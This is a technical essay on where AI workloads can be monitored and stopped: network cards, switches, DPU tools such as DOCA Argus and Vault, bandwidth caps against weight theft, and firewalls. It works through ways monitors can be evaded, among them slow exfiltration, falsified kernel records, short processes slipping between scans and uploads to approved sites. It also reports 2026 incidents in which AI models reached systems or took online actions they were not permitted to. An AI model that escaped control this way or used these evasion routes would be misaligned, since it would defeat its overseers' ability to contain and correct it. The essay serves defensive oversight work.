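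The system then infers how each job divides its work. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the model's layers and exchanges small transfers of constant size with its neighbours. In data parallelism, GPUs process different data with copies of the same model, and they exchange gradients in large transfers of varying size at the end of every training step. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, the system classified every pair of communicating GPUs correctly. Because the gradient exchange marks the end of a step, the system could also reconstruct the timeline of a run to within 0.3%.

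Jiang and colleagues took their records from switches, but every transfer between servers starts and ends at a network card, so the cards could together supply the same data. The back-end cards in a DGX B300 cannot run an ordinary monitoring program, so another computer would have to collect and analyse the data.

However, the researchers built the system to find slow hardware for customers who were training openly. They did not test whether it can tell training from inference (running a finished model) or recognise disguised training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that traffic inside a server or a group of servers is unlikely to distinguish training from inference, because both split models across chips. The size of a job could be a clue, but an owner could break a large job into smaller jobs that look harmless.

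The direction of the traffic might be more useful. When a model's layers are spread over several GPUs, training has to send gradients back from later layers to earlier ones. The same work suggests letting data flow only forward between chips that an operator has declared to hold earlier and later layers. This would probably need custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could fake compliance.

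### Work that never reaches the card

*LLMPrism* had no records of traffic from tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations between GPUs. The GPUs exchange so much data that developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one machine, where the data doesn't cross a network card or a switch. *LLMPrism* therefore had to use a map of the data centre to work out which GPUs in a machine belonged to the same job.

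This gap is much larger in racks that connect their GPUs by NVLink. In a GB300 NVL72, 72 GPUs can exchange data without any of it reaching a network card. Each GPU has about nine times as much bandwidth in each direction over NVLink as over its network card (NVIDIA's figure of 1,800 gigabytes per second for NVLink adds both directions). Computation inside a single GPU produces no traffic.

Large workloads fit within these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Three B300 GPUs have 864 gigabytes of memory, so a single server can run the model without using the back-end network. A rack of 72 GPUs with the same memory each has more than 20 terabytes, which is also enough for a good deal of further training. A monitor should therefore not treat a quiet back-end network as evidence that the GPUs are idle.

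Weights copied to another site, however, normally have to leave through a network card, where a byte counter would register a 671-gigabyte transfer even if it were encrypted. The GPU counters that Benda and colleagues tested, by comparison, probably missed most of their simulated theft. But a thief could spread the transfer over a month, averaging about 260 kilobytes per second, which a busy server's normal traffic could easily hide.

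### The agent request at the card

In the build-failure example, the agent and the model run on the same server. The table shows what the front-end card receives at each step.

| Step | What the card receives |
|---|---|
| 1. The request arrives | The address of the user or gateway, the time and the size; the text only if a gateway has already decrypted it |
| 2. The host prepares the prompt | Nothing |
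| 3. The GPUs compute a reply | Nothing; if the model spans several servers, the back-end cards carry intermediate results |
| 4. The agent opens the log file | Nothing if the file is on a local disk; a storage request and its reply if the file is on another machine |
| 5. The agent posts the cause on the web page | The site's address and usually its name, the time and the amount of data; not the text, if the host encrypts it |

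In step 5, the agent might post only the cause of the failure, or it might also post a password it found in the log. Including the password could make the message a dozen bytes longer, but the card could not be used to determine what those bytes were.

If the agent program runs on a developer's laptop instead, the card in the model's server receives a request and a reply every time the agent calls the model. A monitor could count the agent's steps from these exchanges. It could also estimate how much the agent had read, because the requests typically grow as the agent adds the output of its commands. But the commands run on the laptop, and the post to the web page never passes through the server's card.

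## Can a network card watch programs inside the server?

Traffic doesn't show which program on a server sent it, or what that program did with local files. But a network card can also read the host's memory by DMA, the mechanism it already uses to deliver packets, and that memory holds the kernel's records of every running program. A monitor on the card can read those records without running any software on the host. NVIDIA offers a monitor of this kind, DOCA Argus, for its BlueField cards. (DOCA is NVIDIA's collection of software for the cards.)

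### From raw memory to an alert

NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* for DOCA 3.1 and a 2026 NVIDIA announcement describe a sequence that Argus repeats as long as it runs.

1. Argus works out which version of the Linux kernel the host is running and loads a matching profile. One part of the profile is a symbol map, which gives the layout of the kernel's records, for example how many bytes into a process's record its name begins. The other part lists the memory addresses that the card may read. Some addresses lead to other devices' registers instead of ordinary memory, and NVIDIA warns that merely reading one can change the device's state and crash or freeze the server.
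2. The card reads selected parts of the host's memory by DMA.
3. Argus decodes the bytes. In Linux, each process's record contains the address of the next one, so a monitor that has found one record can follow the chain. Each record also leads to the process's threads, open files, network connections and areas of memory.
4. A policy engine looks for significant changes and compares running programs with a manifest. This is a list of approved programs and libraries, each with a SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes).
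5. Argus writes an event for an ordinary change, such as a new process, and an alert for a likely threat. It can send both to the systems where a security team collects its warnings. Then it pauses and scans again.

Three of the Argus alerts that NVIDIA rates as high in severity illustrate its purpose. "Process Hidden" means that an intruder has concealed a program. A rootkit can remove a process from the list that administrators' tools read while the kernel keeps running it, and a monitor can expose this by comparing several of the kernel's lists. The guide does not explain which method Argus uses. "Reverse Shell Detected" means that a program is taking its input directly from a remote machine, a common way for intruders to control a server. "Foreign Binary Executed" means that a program was not in the original container image or has changed since. A container image packages a program with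 the files it needs so that an operator can start many identical copies.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) describes a small demonstration in which an administrator ran `sleep 100`, a command that does nothing for 100 seconds, on the host. The log on the card then contained the full command, the process's number and user, the program's location, size and hash, and the time it started. So Argus can identify a program from outside the host, at least when nobody is trying to hide it.

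The same log contains three high-severity alerts. Argus reported the sleep program as a foreign binary and two libraries as foreign, although almost every Linux program loads those libraries. The demonstration's settings include no manifest, which probably explains the alerts. An operator who wants useful warnings has to supply an accurate manifest and keep it up to date.

### Model servers and coding agents

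A manifest works best on a server that always runs the same few programs. NVIDIA makes this assumption explicitly, saying that containers started from one image should behave alike, so a difference may be a sign of an intrusion.

A server that only runs a language model fits the assumption fairly well. Argus could reveal a second copy of the model that someone had started without its guard model, because the copy would appear in the kernel's records as a new process and would probably run for hours. NVIDIA says that the hashes of container images can help identify which AI models and agents a server is running. But a model's weights are data, so if they are stored outside the image, someone could replace them without changing the hash of any program.

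Checking programs against a manifest of hashes suits a coding agent much less well, because the agent writes and builds new programs whose hashes no manifest will contain. Since DOCA 3.5, an operator can give the agent's container its own manifest, but that manifest cannot list programs that do not exist yet. The check can also miss harmful actions, because many of them need only approved programs. An agent can delete a folder with the standard deletion command, or run a harmful script in an approved Python interpreter, and every hash will match.

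Another alert, "Binary Executed Not as Intended", might catch some of these cases. It compares a program's location and command-line arguments (the text typed after its name) with those in the container image. But an agent's arguments change from task to task, so the alert would probably also go off during much of the agent's normal work.

### What the kernel's records leave out

NVIDIA's 3.1 guide says Argus does not violate privacy because it extracts information only from kernel structures. Prompts and replies are in the memory of ordinary programs, and activations are on the GPU, so Argus reports none of them.

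In the build-failure example, Argus might report that the agent started a program to open the log, and that one of the agent's processes then connected to the web page's address and sent 2,000 bytes. This report ties the connection to a process, which a monitor could not do from traffic alone, but it would not show whether the 2,000 bytes included a password.

The report might not name the log file either. For an open file, the only fields listed in the 3.1 guide are the process number and the file's number within that process. The guide also lists names and paths for files that a program maps into its memory, but these mostly help identify programs and libraries. According to the 2026 announcement, though, Argus monitors which files each process accesses and what the process does with them.

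The limit to kernel structures is also less strict than it sounds. The guide's list of reported data includes command-line arguments, which Linux keeps in the process's own memory. If someone types an agent's prompt or a password as part of a command, it could end up in the log. The hardware doesn't enforce the limit either, since Argus runs with full privileges on the card so that it can read all of the host's memory.

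A different monitor on the card could therefore search the agent program's memory for prompts. To find them reliably, it would need a map of that program's data, like the one Argus has for the kernel. The map would go out of date whenever the developers changed the program or its libraries. An eBPF monitor attached to the encryption function does not need this map.

NVIDIA used to offer a library, DOCA App Shield, for people who wanted to build their own memory monitors. According to NVIDIA, it could return lists of a host's processes, kernel modules and connections. One NVIDIA example program used it to hash the parts of a process's memory that should never change and recheck them at intervals. NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* lists App Shield as discontinued in DOCA 3.6, the October 2026 release. Argus is not on the list of discontinued software, and NVIDIA has described it as available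 to developers as well as in finished form. But according to the guide, customers who need data that Argus does not already extract should contact NVIDIA.

### Why the records can mislead

Reading a computer's memory from outside is a much older idea than Argus. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed it for virtual machines in 2003 and called it virtual machine introspection, and Petroni and colleagues moved it to an add-in card with Copilot in 2004. Unlike a hypervisor, which can pause a virtual machine while reading its memory, a card reads while the host keeps running. By the time the card follows an address to the next process's record, the kernel may have deleted that record and reused its space.

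Copilot also had a simpler task than Argus. Any change in the parts of the kernel it fingerprinted was suspicious, so the card did not need to interpret the bytes. A list of processes changes constantly, so a fingerprint of it would be useless, and the monitor has to work out which processes the bytes describe. Researchers call this problem the semantic gap.

One difficulty is that the kernel's records refer to each other by virtual addresses, but the card has to find the data at physical ones. To convert between them, a monitor follows the host's page tables, which the kernel maintains in several levels. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* for DOCA 3.0 says that Argus could handle only four levels, so customers whose processors used five had to change the host's startup settings and restart the host. The 3.1 guide no longer lists this restriction.

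The host's kernel writes both the records and the page tables, so an intruder who controls the kernel can influence what the card reads. After Copilot, security researchers demonstrated two general ways to falsify these readings. On some hardware, they could configure the host so that a device and the processor read different contents from the same address. They could also leave the original records in place for the monitor while the kernel used altered copies elsewhere.

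NVIDIA calls host memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity" and says that Argus can still detect threats after an intruder has compromised the operating system. Such detection is plausible when the intruder does not expect a monitor on the card. Running on the card protects Argus's own program from software on the host, but Argus still reads memory that host software can change. In Garfinkel and Rosenblum's terms, it is better protected against attack than against evasion. Neither the guide nor the announcement reports a test in which an intruder who controlled the kernel tried to deceive Argus.

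### What the host has to provide

NVIDIA's guide says that Argus runs independently of the host and needs no integration with it, but its installation instructions are less absolute.

If Argus cannot find a suitable profile, an administrator has to install debugging information on the host, run a script there and copy the resulting files to the card. The administrator must repeat this after every kernel update. If an intruder already controls the host, the files may be wrong.

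A tenant who rents the whole machine can also compile a custom kernel, and Linux has an option that shuffles the fields in some of the kernel's records during compilation. Argus reports an error if a host matches none of its profiles, so the operator would at least learn that the monitor was not working. The operator's contract could require a supported kernel, but tenants would then lose some of the freedom that people rent a whole machine to get.

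The host can also block the card's access through the server's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the memory that each device may read or write. The host's operating system configures this unit. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* says that on a host with virtual machines, the administrator must set the IOMMU to "passthrough", which lets the host's own devices use physical addresses directly. Without virtual machines, the administrator can either use passthrough or switch the unit off. In the `sleep` demonstration, the administrator changed the IOMMU setting by editing the host's startup settings and restarting the server. Anyone who can edit those settings could presumably reverse the change. Using passthrough or switching the IOMMU off also gives up some protection against other faulty or malicious devices in the server.

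Argus also limits how many processes, threads, open files and memory areas it tracks. The operator sets these limits to keep a scan from taking too long or exhausting the card's resources. A workload that starts a very large number of processes could exceed the limit, and Argus would then log that it had reached it.

Argus's support for different machines has grown quickly. In DOCA 3.0 and 3.1, it worked only with Linux on x86 processors, the kind that Intel and AMD make, and NVIDIA had tested it with only one hypervisor, KVM. Release 3.2 added two more hypervisors and beta support for NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processors, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*. NVIDIA extended the Arm support in release 3.2.1, and the 2026 announcement lists both kinds of processor without qualification. Arm support matters for large AI systems such as the GB300 NVL72, which uses Grace processors.

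In DOCA 3.5, NVIDIA also added "key GPU metrics" that Argus collects without a program on the host. The release notes do not specify the metrics or how Argus obtains them. If Argus reads them from the GPU driver's records in host memory, an intruder who controls the kernel could still falsify them.

NVIDIA's *DOCA Services* rates Argus as beta software. Twelve of the sixteen services on the same list have the rating for general availability.

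### Events between two scans

Like Copilot, Argus can miss whatever happens between two readings. Suppose Argus runs an instantaneous scan every T seconds, and a process starts at a random moment and lasts d seconds, where d < T. The probability that a scan finds the process is d/T.

If a process lasts 50 milliseconds and the monitor scans every second, the chance of finding the process is 0.05/1, or 5%. If an agent runs 20 such commands at unrelated times, the monitor has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of finding at least one, but on average it finds only one of the 20. To be sure of finding a 50-millisecond process, the monitor would have to scan at least every 50 milliseconds.

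The one-second interval is only an example. An operator can set the pause between scans in minutes, seconds or milliseconds, but NVIDIA's guides don't give a default or say how long a scan takes. The full interval is the pause plus the scan time, so a pause of a few milliseconds does not guarantee a short interval. A real scan also has to collect details about a process while it exists, so a brief process might appear in the list but end before Argus has computed its hash.

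Many of an agent's commands finish very quickly. Deleting a small folder may take 5 milliseconds, so a scan every second has a 0.5% chance of detecting it. If a Python program that is already running deletes the folder, there is no new process to find. An eBPF monitor on the host would record both deletions if it were attached to the right system calls.

Scans are more likely to catch longer events. A reverse shell open for a minute would be present in about 60 scans. Some of the kernel's records also accumulate, so a scan can recover part of what happened since the previous one. For each TCP connection (the usual kind for web traffic and file transfers), Argus reports the total bytes sent and received, and it can raise an alert when the total passes a threshold. If someone copied a 671-gigabyte model over a single connection, the total would rise from scan to scan, and Argus could name the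 process responsible. A thief could stay under the threshold by using many connections.

NVIDIA's claims about speed do not show how much Argus misses. NVIDIA says in its announcement that its software for the new BlueField-4 card detects threats "up to 1,000x faster" than software-only products that install no program on the monitored machine. It does not name those products or describe a test. If one of them scanned a server once a day, a thousandfold improvement would mean a scan about every 86 seconds, still far too slow to catch most of an agent's commands.

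NVIDIA's software catalogue page *DOCA Argus* calls the design "zero-overhead". This cannot be literally true, since every DMA read takes some of the host's memory bandwidth, and the 2026 announcement more cautiously says "minimal operational overhead". The overhead may well be small, as it was for Copilot, although Copilot did much less with the data. There appear to be no published independent measurements of Argus's overhead, detection rate or false alarms.

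### Encrypted memory

Argus works only if the host's memory can be read from outside, which confidential computing is designed to prevent. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the operator cannot obtain. A device outside the protected area, such as the operator's network card, either gets encrypted data or cannot read the memory at all, so the card can no longer find the kernel's records inside that virtual machine. The hardware blocks a well-intentioned monitor along with an operator trying to steal data because it cannot distinguish between their purposes.

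NVIDIA supports both confidential computing and monitoring with Argus. Its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a confidential configuration in which all of a server's GPUs run in a protected mode and the workload runs in Kata Containers, software that puts containers inside small virtual machines. Argus also supports Kata Containers, but it can examine the programs inside them only if their memory is unencrypted.

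An AI company that rents servers may want this encryption to keep the operator from copying its model's weights, while the operator may want to check that the company is not running something dangerous. With encryption on, the operator can still measure the traffic and use Argus to examine the host's operating system, where the protected virtual machine shows up as a running process. But it cannot list the programs inside the virtual machine. A company that owns both the servers and the model might reasonably leave the encryption off on servers where it is more worried about its agents than about its administrators.

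The monitor could instead run inside the protected virtual machine, where it would regain access to the programs and even to the text. The operator could use attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, to verify that the virtual machine started with the agreed monitor. However, the monitor would again be on the same system as the workload and need protection from it. Alternatively, newer processors let a protected virtual machine verify a device and then give it access to the virtual machine's memory. A tenant could admit the operator's card this way, but would then have to trust the card with the data that the encryption was supposed to keep from the operator.

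## What can each placement stop?

Argus by itself only raises alerts. To stop a program or a transfer, an operator needs a component that the action has to pass through, and all three placements have one.

Suppose the agent in the build-failure example finds a password in the log and tries to send it to an outside website.

| Placement | Available actions | What it could do here |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serving software | Withhold a token, end the reply, or pass the request to another model | End the reply before the command is complete, if a guard model or probe flags it |
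| Host | Deny a system call or kill a process | Deny the connection, or kill the agent program |
| Network card | Drop packets, cap bandwidth, or refuse a file on networked storage | Drop the connection, if the website is not on an approved list |

The serving software can act first because it produces the command one token at a time and can stop before the command is complete. But it has only the text, so it would miss a harmful step inside a build script. A monitor on the host can deny that step and let the rest of the build continue. Killing the process is cruder and does not restore files the process has already deleted.

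The network card acts last and can stop the fewest things. It cannot prevent the deletion of a local folder, because that produces no traffic. But it can still cut the server's connections after an intruder has taken over the kernel, when the host's own controls may no longer work. After the card drops the agent's packets, the agent can keep working inside the server and may look for another way out.

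In a 2026 case study, Cisco describes a laboratory system that combines several of these actions. Guard software checks prompts and replies, a kernel monitor can deny system calls, network rules separate groups of programs, and a firewall is meant to control the link to the internet. The system is designed so that a compromised program must cross five boundaries to send data out. The outer two were not yet in force, and the firewall was in the rack but not configured. Cisco confirmed that the guard software detected malicious prompts and replies, but had not tested whether the network rules block forbidden connections. The case study is therefore weak evidence that the combination would stop data from getting out.

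### Rules for connections

DOCA Flow, NVIDIA's library for sorting packets in the card's hardware, can drop packets as well as count them. According to NVIDIA, one of the library's core uses is a layer 4 firewall, which allows or refuses traffic by address, protocol and port number. The firewall also tracks connections, so it can, for example, let in a website's reply to a request from the server but drop a packet from the same website that belongs to no open connection. This works for encrypted traffic too, because the hardware needs only the headers.

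The simplest way to use a network card to monitor an agent is to give the card a list of approved destinations. In the AgentSight test, a second language model had to detect that sending a list of user accounts to an outside server did not fit the agent's task. A card with an approved list would have dropped the connection without analyzing the prompt, unless the server was on the list.

The list's weak point is the sites it has to include. An agent that writes software often needs a code-hosting site, where anyone can open an account and receive uploads. The card cannot distinguish an upload of the user's code from one of the user's passwords. NVIDIA says security companies can also use DOCA Flow to build firewalls that inspect content, but such firewalls need readable payloads, which the card often does not get.

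### BlueField Astra

In a conventional AI server, software on the host configures the back-end network cards, so a tenant who rents the whole machine could change the cards' settings. NVIDIA designed BlueField Astra to prevent this in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer rack of 72 GPUs. In each server, dedicated links connect a BlueField-4 DPU to the back-end cards, which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs. The operator sends rules to the DPU through a separate management port. The DPU programs these rules into the SuperNICs, which apply them to traffic in hardware. The tenant can use the SuperNICs to move data but cannot read or change the rules.

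NVIDIA says the DPU controls all network traffic into and out of the server, but the DPU does not inspect all of it. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by NVIDIA, lists four back-end links of 1.6 terabits per second for each server and one link of 800 gigabits per second to the DPU. The DPU's link provides about a ninth of the total bandwidth. Traffic on the back-end links passes through the SuperNICs under the DPU's rules, without reaching the DPU's processor cores.

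Redirecting all the traffic to those cores would not work, because the five links carry 900 gigabytes per second at full speed and the BlueField-4 in the talk can move only 275 gigabytes per second in and out of its memory.

Astra greatly extends what an operator can stop, but adds much less to what a monitor can read. After an alert, the operator could cut a server off from both the front-end and back-end networks at once, even if the tenant controlled everything on the host. Astra's rules could also keep one tenant's GPUs from exchanging data with another's, but they would not affect traffic over NVLink.

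### On the card or in the switch?

Traffic between servers also passes through switches, so an operator could put the firewall there instead. Cisco sells a firewall for each position.

The switch version, the N9300 Series, has built-in DPUs. According to Cisco (2026), these apply the same kind of connection rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. One model has 24 ports of 100 gigabits each, so if every port were busy, the DPUs could check only a third of the traffic, and on the other model about a fifth. Administrators choose which virtual networks the switch redirects to the DPUs, and traffic on any other network passes without these checks. The DPUs are off until a customer turns on the security service, for which Cisco charges separately.

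A switch protects every server connected to it, including those without a DPU, and taking over a server does not in itself give an attacker control of the switch. But the switch cannot block traffic that stays inside a server. A firewall on a DPU can filter traffic between two virtual machines on the same server if the operator routes that traffic through the DPU.

Capacity also favours the card. Cisco's Javed Asghar considers the switches an entry-level option that falls short when servers have links of 400 or 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Field Day, which hosted his presentation. Cisco is therefore putting its firewall on BlueField cards, and says each card can check 400 gigabits per second. Eight servers with one card each could check 3,200 gigabits per second in total, four times as much as one switch. These are Cisco's figures for its own products, and it did not plan to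 make the card version generally available until the last quarter of 2026.

The card version can also use more specific rules, such as one that keeps test agents away from a customer database. To apply that rule, the firewall has to identify the test agents. Cisco gets this information from software that runs on each server and collects the labels administrators have given to containers. The card enforces the rule outside the host's control, but an intruder who could change the labels might cause the card to apply the wrong rule.

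An operator can first run the card's firewall in a monitoring mode, which records the connections that programs normally make, and turn on blocking later. This suits a model server whose connections rarely change. But an agent may need to visit new sites, so a list of allowed connections built from past traffic would block some legitimate work.

### Files and memory

Refusing connections does not stop an agent from reading or changing files it should leave alone. DOCA Vault is NVIDIA's tool for controlling access to files from the card. NVIDIA says Vault handles a request in four steps.

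1. Another program on the card, DOCA SNAP, makes networked storage look like a local drive. The host's operating system uses its standard storage drivers, and its requests go to the card.
2. When a program asks for a file, Vault holds the request.
3. Vault uses data from Argus to identify the process that made the request. It combines this with the name of the file and the action, such as opening, reading or writing.
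4. It checks the combination against the operator's rules and either passes the request to storage or refuses it.

An operator could use Vault to let only the model server read the weights, blocking every other program, including the agent's scripts. Vault can also restrict which programs may run and prevent the creation of new files. It covers only storage that the host reaches through the card, so it would not control an ordinary disk inside the server.

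NVIDIA says Vault keeps enforcing its rules even if an intruder compromises the operating system. That may well be true, but Vault relies on Argus to identify the process, so an intruder who controlled the kernel might be able to disguise a malicious program as the model server. A request could also come from a process that started after Argus's last scan. Operating systems also usually keep recently read files in memory, where a second program may be able to read them without a new request to storage. NVIDIA does not explain how Vault handles these cases and has not published a test of Vault.

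SADRA, the research prototype that checks requests for memory in other machines, identifies the requester differently. Rasifard and colleagues designed it for data centres that keep some memory in separate machines and share it among servers. Each process receives a token that specifies which region of memory the process may use and how. The token carries a cryptographic tag, so the card rejects altered tokens. The process then submits its requests as follows.

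1. The process sends a request, with its token, through a hardware queue on its server's network card.
2. The card checks the token and the queue. A token that belongs to one process fails if it arrives through another's queue.
3. The card replaces the process's token with one of its own and forwards the request.
4. The card on the memory machine checks this second token against the current permissions and allows or rejects the request.

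The last check lets a program withdraw permission immediately. When one program revokes another's permission to read its data, the card on the memory machine starts refusing the second program's requests, even if the card at the other end has not yet received the change. An operator could use the same mechanism to withdraw an agent's access in the middle of a task.

Rasifard and colleagues measured how the checks affected performance on three machines with programmable chips. The checks changed throughput by no more than 1% in 94 of 96 configurations, and in all 96 they added less than a microsecond to the average request time. The researchers also ran a recommendation model that kept some of its data in the remote memory. The cards checked up to 1.42 million requests per second, and the model ran at most 1.8% slower. The checks did not change its outputs.

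The prototype also rejected every forged, excessive, revoked or cross-tenant request that the researchers tried. These tests covered a few kinds of attack, and the security proofs apply to a mathematical model of SADRA rather than the roughly 20,000 lines of hardware code in the prototype. An intruder who controlled the kernel could presumably take over an authorised process and send requests through that process's queue, and the card would accept them. SADRA would still confine the intruder to memory that some process on that server had permission to use. Like Vault, it checks whether a program may have the data but cannot check what the program will do with it.

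### Copying a model's weights

A cap on outgoing bandwidth needs even less information. A model's weights are so large that copying them through a slow connection takes a long time, so the card does not have to identify the program or read the data. Copying S bytes of weights at a limit of R bits per second takes 8S/R seconds. The table applies this formula to one terabyte of weights.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
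|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second, a BlueField-4's full speed | 10 seconds |
| 1.6 gigabits per second | 83 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A limit of one megabit per second might be practical for a training cluster that has little data to send out. A service with many users needs far more. If it streams a million tokens per second at about 200 bytes each, it sends 1.6 gigabits per second of legitimate replies. A thief who could replace those replies with weights would take about a terabyte in 83 minutes.

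Most of the 200 bytes are packaging, since a token of English text is only about four characters long. If the service sent its replies in large batches, it could perhaps manage with 32 megabits per second, and the copy would take almost three days, but users would no longer see the reply appear word by word. Some companies add random padding to hide the length of tokens, which increases the bandwidth that the service needs.

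Limits on individual cards help most against an intruder who has not spread far. If 1,000 servers share the million tokens equally, each needs only 1.6 megabits per second. With that limit on every card, a thief who controlled one server would need 58 days to copy the weights, but one who controlled all 1,000 could copy a different part from each and again finish in 83 minutes.

Even a strict limit only delays the theft, so someone has to notice it in the meantime. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the systems that hold the company's model weights. Security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. It also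 said that introducing the controls had forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems.

The announcement does not give the limit or name the device that enforces it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. This leaves fewer routes for a thief to use, but approved connections still need a bandwidth limit. The August post does not mention one, so it is unclear from the post whether Anthropic has reached the low limits it was aiming for.

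### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI models reached computers they were not supposed to. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests required the models to run without their usual cyber safeguards. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside company had mistakenly left it open in the test environment.

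The models' commands were in the conversation text, so a monitor in the serving software or the agent program could have stopped them. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A network card or switch in the test environment could have dropped every connection except the one to the model. That would have required no judgement about the model's behaviour, because a sealed environment has no other legitimate traffic. A card in the server that ran the model would have been much less useful, because it would have carried only prompts and replies if the tools ran on a separate machine.

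Connection records would also have made it easier to search for earlier cases. Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). With complete network logs from the sealed environments, it could have searched for connections to outside addresses. It is unclear whether anyone kept such logs. The office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic who collected and reviewed them, and says the company's first response did not address the question.

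In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Blocking all outside traffic would not have been an option, but the network card could have limited the model to approved addresses if the testers had been able to list them in advance. Otherwise, a monitor would have had to read the model's commands and compare them with the permitted scope of the test.

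Anthropic has since added controls of both kinds. A classifier now looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to block all connections by default except the one to the model, and to check this before every evaluation.

OpenAI's case was different because the test environment was sealed. According to Anthropic's account of OpenAI's disclosure, the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. A monitor inside that environment might have failed along with it, so a separate control on the network would have been more valuable. But OpenAI already had some of the evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that an internal team had observed the models' unauthorised communication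 as early as late May, and that nobody escalated its significance. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed in July. Another source of data would have helped only if someone had acted on it or a rule had blocked the communication automatically.

How much a network control can stop also depends on what it checks. DNS translates website names into network addresses, and a DNS filter controls which names a program can look up. A firewall on the card controls which addresses the program can exchange packets with, whether or not it looked up a name first. Suppose a training environment relies on a DNS filter, and an agent gets past it and sends a query to an outside chatbot. A firewall that allows only approved addresses could stop the query, unless the agent reached the chatbot through one of those addresses.

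## How long does each placement have to decide?

A list of approved addresses takes almost no time to apply because the operator has already made the decision. A monitor that judges each case needs longer, and data may keep leaving the server while it decides. The table shows typical times for one decision, once the monitor has the data it needs. It also shows how much data an 800-gigabit link, the BlueField-4's maximum, carries in that time.

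| What makes the decision | Time | Data carried meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the card's hardware | 15 nanoseconds per large packet | 1.5 kilobytes |
| A small classifier on a GPU | 20 microseconds | 2 megabytes |
| A small classifier on a card's Arm cores | 2.3 milliseconds | 230 megabytes |
| An 8-gigabyte guard model on a BlueField-4 | At least 29 milliseconds | 2.9 gigabytes |
| A person who answers an alert within a minute | 60 seconds | 6 terabytes |

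At that speed, the person would be 50 seconds too late to stop a thief from copying a terabyte of weights, so a monitor that slow also needs a bandwidth cap.

### The BlueField-4's budget

ServeTheHome lists the BlueField-4 with 64 cores at 1.7 billion cycles per second and 275 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. At 800 gigabits per second, a packet of 1,500 bytes (the usual maximum on the internet) takes 8 × 1,500 / (800 × 10^9) seconds, or 15 nanoseconds, to arrive. If the cores share the packets equally, each core gets one every 64 × 15 = 960 nanoseconds and has about 1,600 cycles to process it.

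The smallest Ethernet packets take up 84 bytes on the wire, including the gap between packets, so one can arrive every 0.84 nanoseconds. That leaves about 90 cycles per packet. A fetch from main memory typically takes around 100 nanoseconds, or 170 cycles, so a program that waited for even one fetch per packet would fall behind.

The cores also have other work. In NVIDIA's talk, the card used 16 cores to reach 20 million storage operations per second. With those cores busy, a monitor would have about 1,200 cycles for each large packet.

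Memory bandwidth is just as tight. The link delivers 100 gigabytes per second, so writing every packet to the card's memory and reading it back once would take 200 of the 275 gigabytes per second available. Many server processors avoid this by putting arriving packets straight into their cache. The BlueField-3 lacks that feature, and *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* reports 625 times as much memory traffic on the card as on an x86 server with the feature. NVIDIA's datasheet for the BlueField-4 does not mention it.

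According to the same datasheet, the card can have up to 128 gigabytes of memory, so an 8-gigabyte guard model (about 8 billion weights at one byte each) would fit. But a conventional language model has to read all its weights to process even one token. At 275 gigabytes per second, this takes the card 29 milliseconds if nothing else is using the memory. Almost two million large packets can arrive in that time. A B300 GPU has a memory bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second, so it can read the same weights in 1 millisecond.

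Both figures are minimums because they exclude the time spent on arithmetic. If the guard model writes 50 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, it must read the weights about 50 times, which takes at least 1.5 seconds on the card and 50 milliseconds on the GPU.

### Classifiers that fit on network hardware

Much smaller classifiers can keep up with the traffic. A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as whether the average packet is longer than 500 bytes, in which each result determines the next comparison. *immUNITY* (2026) uses a tree on a SmartNIC to clear harmless flows (a flow is the series of packets in one connection). The tree can classify a flow when its third packet arrives. If it classifies the flow as benign, the card adds the flow to a filter in a switch, and the flow needs no deeper analysis. In a test on recorded internet traffic, the tree cleared 98% of the benign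 flows, and 93% of the flows it cleared were benign. *immUNITY* reports that the tree rarely cleared malicious flows.

A neural network can also fit if its designers quantise it, which means storing its numbers in very few bits. *FSNIC* (O'Cuill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one-bit inputs and two-bit intermediate values, and turns the network into lookup tables for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The circuit collects packet lengths, directions and connection flags from eight packets of a flow, and the network then classifies the flow in 6 nanoseconds. On one standard dataset of attack traffic, its accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 86.9% for a version that classified packets one at a time. On another, its accuracy was 96.4% and it missed 7.1% of the attacks. These results come from a simulation with recorded traffic, and a BlueField card has no FPGA to run the circuit.

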